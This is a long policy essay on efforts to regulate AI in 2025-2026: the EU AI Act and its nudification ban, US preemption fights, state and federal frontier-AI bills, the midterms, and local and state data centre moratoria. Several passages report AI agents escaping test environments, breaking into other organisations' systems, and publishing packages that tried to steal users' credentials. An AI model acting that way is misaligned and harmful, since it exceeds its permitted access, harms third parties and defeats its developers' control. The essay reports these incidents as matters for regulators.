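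The ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not offer a system intended for either purpose. It also may not offer a general image generator that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use this way, unless it has taken reasonable precautions. These could include removing such images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and scanning its output. The ban also applies to anyone who uses an AI system to make this material, even if the system was on the market before December.

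However, the ban applies only when a company puts a system on the market or someone uses it, so it does not stop developers from building image generators that can produce such material. This limits what the EU can do about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A developer need only take reasonable corrective steps, and the regulation takes into account how the developer released the system, giving open-source releases as an example. The authorities can still pursue people who misuse a downloaded copy if they can find them.

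Luck and a narrow subject did much to speed this ban. A suitable bill was already in progress and had a fixed deadline. The victims were identifiable, the harm was easy to understand, and few politicians wanted to defend the apps. A cap on frontier training would have none of these advantages. It would threaten some of the world's richest companies to prevent harms that are still mostly predictions, at least until a serious accident occurs.

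### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models were tested almost immediately. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her as saying that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

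*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

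It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research and generally does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because both took place during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

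The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines the OpenAI case. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the Act essentially applies only to models on the EU market. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement may bring the whole incident under the Act. Some legal scholars go further and argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the Commission cannot enforce the rules until launch.

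Developers must report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and never adapted it to general-purpose models. It covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers generally take "property" to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only data might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported its July breach to the AI Office but not a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

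The institute wants regulators and courts to interpret these provisions according to their purpose, which is to warn the authorities about dangerous models. On that reading, it should not matter much whether a model that attacks a European organisation is on sale in Europe. The opposing lawyers read the provisions more literally, and companies facing large fines can fairly expect to know in advance what the law covers. If regulators and courts adopt the literal reading, the strictest duties will apply to models that developers consider safe enough to release, but may not apply to an unreleased model that does more damage.

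### Whether rapid deployment delayed the law

ChatGPT's arrival gave the negotiators more to argue about and may have delayed the AI Act. The delay cannot have been very large, since the EU agreed on the Act in a little over three years, while the GDPR took more than four without any comparable surprise.

ChatGPT's release had a clearer effect on the content of the law. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private until 2025, the EU might have passed an AI Act with few rules for frontier models. Legislators added such rules late, and they have applied since August 2025, more than two years ahead of the high-risk duties at the centre of the Commission's proposal.

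The popularity of nudification apps worked against their developers. The Omnibus cites "the deployment and widespread use" of these systems as a reason for amending the Act, and describes their proliferation as creating an urgent need for a ban. Wide use protects a product from a ban only when its users would be worse off without it and can say so. The people in the fake images had never chosen to use the apps, and they had a more persuasive complaint than the users did.

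Speed did help developers in one less obvious way. Legislators wrote the rules for general-purpose models with the products of 2022 and 2023 in mind, when the visible risks came from publicly released chatbots. By 2026 some of the most alarming incidents involved agents inside companies' own test environments, where the Act's authority is doubtful. Because of this pacing problem, the Act may have come too late to cover unreleased models, though it came in time for released ones. The EU could close that gap by amending the Act again, and the Omnibus is evidence that it can do so in under a year.

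### The record

| | The AI Act | Italy's suspension of ChatGPT | The nudification ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call for the restriction | April 2021, in the Commission's proposal; general-purpose models came in after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | 20 March 2023, when the Garante received the report of a breach | Mid-January 2026, from members of the European Parliament |
| When it became binding | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | 30 March 2023, ten days later; lifted on 28 April | 2 December 2026, about ten and a half months later |
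| What developers built or released in between | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several generations of more capable models | Nothing that affected the decision | Changes to Grok on X that left its built-in assistant unaffected |
| Whether that changed the outcome | Yes, but mostly by adding rules for general-purpose models; late standards and lobbying explain the high-risk delay | No: OpenAI met the regulator's conditions | No: the apps' wide use was a reason for the ban |

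## The attempt to block US state AI laws

Since 2025, the Trump administration, some members of Congress and parts of the AI industry have tried to stop US states from regulating AI. If they had succeeded, developers would have had more time to release models and win users before facing binding rules. Uber benefited from a similar move when the Texas legislature overrode Austin's ride-hailing rules.

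The attempt relies on preemption, Congress's power to forbid states to regulate a subject even if it sets no rules of its own. Supporters usually say they want one set of rules for the whole country and a lead over China. They rarely describe preemption as a way to let AI become entrenched, but whatever their motive, a bar on state laws gives AI more time to do so before it is restricted.

### The ten-year bar and the executive order

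On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, four times as long as ChatGPT had existed. It put no federal rules in their place. Supporters warned that without the clause, the United States would lose the AI race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

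Some members had not noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about it and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the bar so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then turned against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

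That autumn, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding.

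An executive order cannot cancel a state law. A court has to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI. The order could still discourage state legislators who did not want a lawsuit, but any such effect was limited. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that both Republican and Democratic states continued to pursue AI laws.

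### What the states enacted

California's legislature took up an AI safety bill before anyone in Congress proposed blocking state AI laws. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires companies to disclose how they are addressing risk. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, just over a week after Trump's order. Illinois followed in July 2026.

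The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main dates and duties:

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
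| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's own plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its models. None of the three laws caps training or requires a state's approval before release, so a developer could obey all of them and still build a far more powerful model on its original schedule. The states defended their right to regulate but have used it for much weaker measures than a pause or a ban.

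California's and New York's laws have nevertheless influenced Congress. Both states define a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could cause the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a federal draft of June 2026 left out this test. The bill that followed in July included it. That bill defines the risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). When Anthropic drafted its own federal bill that autumn, the wording again resembled California's.

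### Later drafts, with more regulation and less preemption

The June draft was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have frozen state laws about AI development for three years. In return, the federal government would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer groups objected and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

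On 23 July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill's preemption covered three functions instead of every state law on development. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.

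In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had a narrower plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

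Anthropic showed members of Congress a confidential draft bill in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would preempt some state laws. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would test the models, and AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

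None of these proposals became law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). According to Basu, House Speaker Mike Johnson was willing to bring members back to vote on a solution if one existed, but he did not want Congress to adopt rules hastily, before it understood them.

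### The case for preemption

An AI company usually offers the same model in every state. If each state wrote its own rules, the company might have to run different tests, file different reports and meet different deadlines for a single product. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the July bill, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Uniform standards also have a democratic argument in their favour. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere to save trouble, Californian legislators in effect decide for Texans, who cannot vote them out.

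The patchwork is small so far. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's. The main duties in the three frontier laws do not conflict, and the argument for preemption would be much stronger if they did. Supporters of preemption can fairly answer that more states will pass laws and that the differences may grow.

Small companies have fewer lawyers to keep track of state AI laws. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the July bill for focusing on the few companies that build the most powerful models and sparing start-ups. But the state frontier laws also place their heaviest duties on large developers, which in New York means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Concern for small firms is a better argument against broader state laws, such as rules for every business that uses software to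 screen job applicants. The 2025 bar would have blocked many such laws.

Supporters also argue that regulation would give China the lead. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by removing rules will last, that the rules substantially slow innovation, and that removing them makes the country safer overall.

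Abiri rejects all three. He disputes that a lead would last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But someone who fears China could see a narrow lead as a reason to avoid delay. The dispute then depends on how much a given rule would slow development. Publishing a safety framework should hardly delay a company that spends billions of dollars on a model, while a licensing system or a cap on training might delay it a great deal. Abiri also argues that good regulation can encourage innovation, but some of his evidence comes from environmental standards for industries such as carmaking, and it gives weaker support to rules on frontier AI.

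On security, Abiri argues that a country that races without safeguards also makes dangerous capabilities easier for its enemies to obtain. This is a reason for some level of government to regulate AI, but someone could accept his whole argument and still prefer a strict federal law that replaced the state ones.

### The case against preemption

The main objection to the 2025 bar was that Congress would have removed state rules without replacing them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed it for that reason. According to Parekh, Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that a federal law should primarily set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas. Anthropic's October draft would have preempted some state laws, so Amodei does not object to all preemption.

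A bill that sets federal rules can still leave a gap if it overrides state laws before those rules take effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, found this fault in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have overridden state laws immediately, but it relied on a private market of auditors that ARI expected to take years to set up. Illinois had just decided to require independent audits from 2028, and under the July bill, developers might have escaped those audits before federal ones were ready.

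ARI also objected that the preemption had no end date, unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft. It warned that the clause was loosely drafted and might block ordinary patient and consumer safety laws as well as laws on catastrophic risks. ARI added that the July bill would still let developers decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model.

Congress's slowness is another reason to keep state laws. California had a frontier AI law in force 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, even though the governor vetoed that bill. More than three years after Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing body, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law. States can also learn from one another, as Illinois did when it added audits to duties that California and New York had already adopted.

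Supporters of a compromise answered that a federal bill needed enough votes to pass. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the July bill "not perfect" but wanted one that could get through that Congress and become law. Preemption was the part most likely to attract Republicans and AI companies, so dropping it might have meant no federal law. The November elections weakened that argument, because Democrats no longer needed as many Republican votes.

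### Campaign money and opinion polls

Both sides raised money for those elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single national standard for AI, announced more than $100 million in funding at its launch in August 2025. Its backers included Andreessen's firm a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These sums are early pledges, not total spending.

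The technology journalist Casey Newton gives a much larger figure. He thinks Elon Musk and pro-AI campaign groups spent close to $500 million and had little to show for it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). This includes Musk's political spending, so it does not measure how much the industry spent to influence AI policy.

Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, while groups that campaign for AI safety did well. Because a group's record in a landslide depends heavily on which party's candidates it supported, the result is weak evidence that voters were rejecting Leading the Future's views on AI. It may still affect Congress, because members who feared the industry's money now have less reason to. Hashim and colleagues report that AI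 spending in the 2028 campaign is likely to far exceed that of 2026.

The American public was already wary of AI when Congress considered the ten-year bar. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Late in 2026, a poll for the news site Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Neither result shows how much AI matters to people when they vote, since someone can favour a slowdown and still choose a candidate based on another issue, such as grocery prices.

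### How far AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the victories. Newton considers anger about AI and the power of technology companies an important cause, alongside high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. He cites Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI.

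Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, agrees that AI was rarely the headline issue but writes that the elections may prove a turning point for the industry. Democrats won almost everywhere, so a few victories by candidates who attacked data centres show little about whether the attacks helped. The local ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding directly on AI's infrastructure, but many may have been thinking about noise and electricity bills.

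The analysts agree more about what happens next. Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, writes that candidates now have to take a position on AI. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and compulsory testing. Newton is less confident, because Congress also promised to regulate social media after 2016 and never meaningfully did.

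### The three federal bills of late 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of them would preempt stronger state laws. Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to suspend most state AI laws without offering any federal regulation in return.

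Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally joined the new one. Senator Adam Schiff introduced his licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy said it allowed Utah to set its own safeguards.

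Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. That would cover a system like the one that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

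Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the SAFE AI Act became law. If Trump signed it at the end of March 2027, they would apply from the end of September 2028, more than five years after Altman's request. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately, so a developer could not count on the full 18 months.

The other two bills could also take a long time to start working. The MONITOR Act needs an office that can judge applications and outside organisations that can test the models. The FRONTIER Act needs similar organisations. ARI warned that a market of auditors would take years to develop under the July version, and the same may be true of both these bills. The delay would do less damage than under the July version, because state laws would stay in force while the federal system was set up.

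Sponsors will also need to reintroduce all three proposals in the next Congress, because unpassed bills expire when the current one ends on 3 January 2027.

### The presidential veto

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 of the 435 House members. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to pass a bill. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House if every member voted.

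Basu predicted in September that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable until early 2029, whichever party won Congress, because any serious bill had to survive Trump's veto. Hashim thinks the defeat might change Trump's mind, particularly if AI companies soften their opposition. The administration has already moved somewhat from its 2025 approach. It issued an executive order on access to new models in June 2026, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

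In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto. He hopes it will push Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Such a weak law could pass sooner than the SAFE AI Act, and would let developers continue much as before unless the states passed stricter laws of their own.

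### The record

| | State laws on frontier AI | A federal law on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| First call for the restriction | February 2024, in California's SB 1047 | May 2023 at the latest, when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing body |
| When it became binding | January 2026 in California; January 2027 in New York and Illinois | Not yet; most of the SAFE AI Act would apply 18 months after enactment |
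| What developers built or released in between | Several generations of frontier models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models and GPT-5 | The same models, and much more capable ones in 2026 |
| Whether that changed the outcome | No: the attempts to block state laws failed, although a veto had already replaced SB 1047 with a milder law | Undecided: developers have gained more than three years, but the newest bills are stricter than those of summer 2026 |

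## Proposals to halt data centre construction

Hundreds of local governments have paused or banned construction of the data centres needed to train AI, while state laws on frontier AI do not limit what companies can train. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a pause on construction. A bill in Congress would stop it nationwide.

### Why buildings are easier to restrict than software

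A large data centre takes up land, needs as much electricity as a town and cannot move once built. Officials can find it easily, and they do not have to understand AI to refuse a building permit. Phil Zimmermann, by contrast, could give away his encryption software, PGP, because copying it cost almost nothing and it ran on a home computer.

State and local authorities have most of the legal powers they need to halt data centre construction. Towns and counties control land use, states issue environmental permits, and grid operators decide when a large customer can connect. A council can pause construction quickly because it can use existing powers, just as Italy's regulator suspended ChatGPT quickly by using an existing privacy law.

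Like data centres, chips are physical. Only a few factories make them, and governments can stop shipments at the border. But chips are small enough to smuggle, so export controls are easier to evade than building permits.

Data centres have fewer defenders than Uber had. A chatbot's users live all over the world and would not notice if a company cancelled one site, but nearby residents hear the cooling fans. The builders' main local allies are construction unions and towns that need tax revenue.

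### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill on 25 March 2026. It aims to slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Sanders said Congress was "way behind" in understanding the technology. Like people who argue that innovation should outpace restrictions, the sponsors accept that law is slower than technology, but they want to slow the technology down.

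The bill would bar anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data centre once it became law. The U.S. Senate text covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. An inspector could check power and cooling without knowing what the computers were doing, so a company could not avoid the ban by disguising its work. The definition might also cover a large scientific computer that has little to do with AI.

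The halt would end only after Congress had passed laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment;
- let affected communities reject a data centre;
- deny data centres government subsidies and require union jobs with strong labour standards.

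One of these laws would also have to state explicitly that the halt was over. A Congress that agreed on AI safety but not on union labour would not meet the conditions. It could still repeal the halt with an ordinary law, so the conditions would bind later legislators more politically than legally.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI use, to any country without comparable laws. This is meant to stop the work from moving abroad, though a country that made its own chips could still build data centres. The ban would apply to China and probably to most American allies, since few countries have laws on all these subjects.

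In December 2025, more than 200 advocacy groups asked congressional leaders for a federal halt to data centre construction. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch led the groups and that their letter was about electricity bills and the climate. Sanders was the first member of Congress to support the demand, and he added the dangers of AI itself to the reasons for a halt. Noor judged Sanders's bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

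### What the states have done

In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to ban data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, which would have made Maine the first state with a pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. Her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* explains that she supported a temporary pause and would have signed one that exempted a $550 million project at a closed mill in Jay. The developers already had a contract and several permits, and they promised more than 800 construction jobs.

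The Maine House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds required (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). One popular project that had not yet opened had protected every other developer in the state.

New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on new data centres above 20 megawatts on 4 June. Governor Kathy Hochul had said the issue should be left to municipalities, but on 14 July she signed a narrower executive order. It suspends certain state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects. Hochul expects the study to take up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline.

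Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* adds that the order applies to incomplete permit applications, so a developer that had already completed its application could avoid the pause. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the legislature's stricter bill was on its way to Hochul in December.

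Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's electricity grid pending an audit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Pennsylvania now requires the local government's consent before issuing state permits for data centres.

Legislators in 15 states have introduced bills to pause construction, according to a count cited by the North Dakota Legislature. Maryland's bill stalled in committee in February. Lawmakers in Virginia, which has the country's largest data centre market, have also proposed pauses, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). Colorado legislators are drafting a pause for 2027. Washington state's governor has backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups there demand a pause.

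### Local pauses and bans

Most local restrictions are temporary. Deseret News (2026) cites a tracker that listed 69 active pauses in April, most of them lasting six to 12 months. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported at the end of June that local governments had passed more than 300 pauses and bans since 2023, the vast majority in 2026. By October the figure was nearly 500, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). These counts use different methods, so they cannot give a reliable rate of growth.

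The table includes examples from Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, and Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026).

| Place | Decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | Paused, 16 June 2026 | One year |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | Paused, 30 June 2026 | 18 months |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Paused, 3 August 2026 | Six months |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Paused, 10 August 2026 | Through 2031 |
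| Denver, Colorado | Paused by August 2026 | Until 21 May 2027 |
| Aurora, Colorado | Rejected a pause by August 2026 | None |
| Monterey Park, California | Banned by 88% of voters, by August 2026 | Permanent |

On midterm election day, data centres featured in 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Voters chose some form of restriction in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four others banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

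### xAI's data centre in Memphis

Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI installed portable gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and argued about permits afterwards.

The company installed the first turbines between August and December 2025 without air permits, according to a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. By April 2026 there were at least 27, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reports that by July state regulators had counted 69, and that the plant's capacity of about 1,775 megawatts rivalled that of the largest power plants in Mississippi. That month, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) revealed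 regulators' emails about the missing permits.

xAI did have some official support. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company that it would not need permits. The regulator considered the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months.

The NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official testified that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, so a customer was helping to defend the company's power supply. This entrenchment differs from Uber's because it depends on a single powerful user.

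On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over its gas turbines in Mississippi, ruling that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the regulator had told xAI otherwise but said its opinion did not bind the court. The court had ruled against the Justice Department on 19 October. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). The court has yet to decide whether xAI must pay penalties or install pollution controls.

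The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, xAI would owe up to about $3.4 million a day. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, 495 megawatts would bring in about $14 million to $16 million a day, so the maximum fine would take at most a quarter of that revenue. xAI's actual revenue may be lower, and it has other costs. But a company that expects only a fine has a strong reason to build before getting a permit. An order to switch off the turbines would be a much greater deterrent.

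### How much money is at stake

About 700 large data centres were under construction in the United States in May 2026, in addition to 3,000 already operating, according to Deseret News. If each of the 700 cost as much as the Jay project, the total would be about $385 billion. This is only a rough estimate of what companies have committed, because costs vary widely. A site Google proposed in Hermantown, Minnesota, would cost $2 billion.

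Press reports in September, citing Data Center Watch, put the value of disrupted projects at $68 billion, less than a fifth of the rough total. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) argues that studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks may do little to slow construction, because AI companies need more computing power to justify their valuations.

Money on this scale gives developers, lenders and builders a strong reason to oppose a national halt. That money protects finished data centres better than planned ones. Most restrictions leave existing sites alone, so a town can refuse a new data centre without closing any, just as New York City froze the size of Uber's fleet without taking cars off the road.

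### Whether construction moves elsewhere

Critics of New York's pause say it will drive investment out of the state, as WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports. They have not measured the effect, but they are probably right about some projects, because companies often have several possible sites. xAI's choice of Southaven shows how easily a company can put part of a project in another state.

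New York's pause would have little effect on national data centre capacity even if no projects moved to other states. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Virginia had 11,275 megawatts, about 17 times as much.

Restrictions can spread to the places where developers might go next. Superior passed a pause on data centres after Google proposed one in neighbouring Hermantown. Harpersville had received no proposal when it acted, but developers had approached nearby towns. As more communities do this, developers will find it harder to avoid a pause by moving to a nearby town. They can still turn to the many places that want the jobs, and only a state or federal rule would stop them.

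On its own, a federal halt would push construction abroad. The export ban is meant to prevent this by stopping companies from shipping American hardware to more permissive countries. But if the ban worked, American chipmakers would lose many of their foreign customers, who would then have a reason to develop their own suppliers.

### Whether better algorithms make a halt pointless

A construction halt could not stop AI from advancing, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. Even on the lowest estimate discussed earlier, better methods would triple the effective compute of that hardware each year.

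A halt to construction could still slow AI considerably. The federal bill would bar companies from upgrading their existing sites, which would probably prevent them from replacing old chips with faster ones. They would have to divide a nearly fixed supply of computing power among training, research and a growing number of users. They could favour training for a while, but only by giving customers a slower or more expensive service.

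Local pauses on data centre construction have a limited effect. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that they will not slow projects already under way. They therefore offer little to someone who mainly fears superintelligence, though they may be enough for a family worried that a data centre nearby would disturb its sleep.

### Whether fast building has led to more restrictions

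More restrictions have so far followed rapid construction. *Moratorium Nation*, a study of 222 local pauses on various kinds of development, found very few until 2023. The number rose sharply in 2025 and early 2026 as data centre proposals reached communities with no zoning rules for them.

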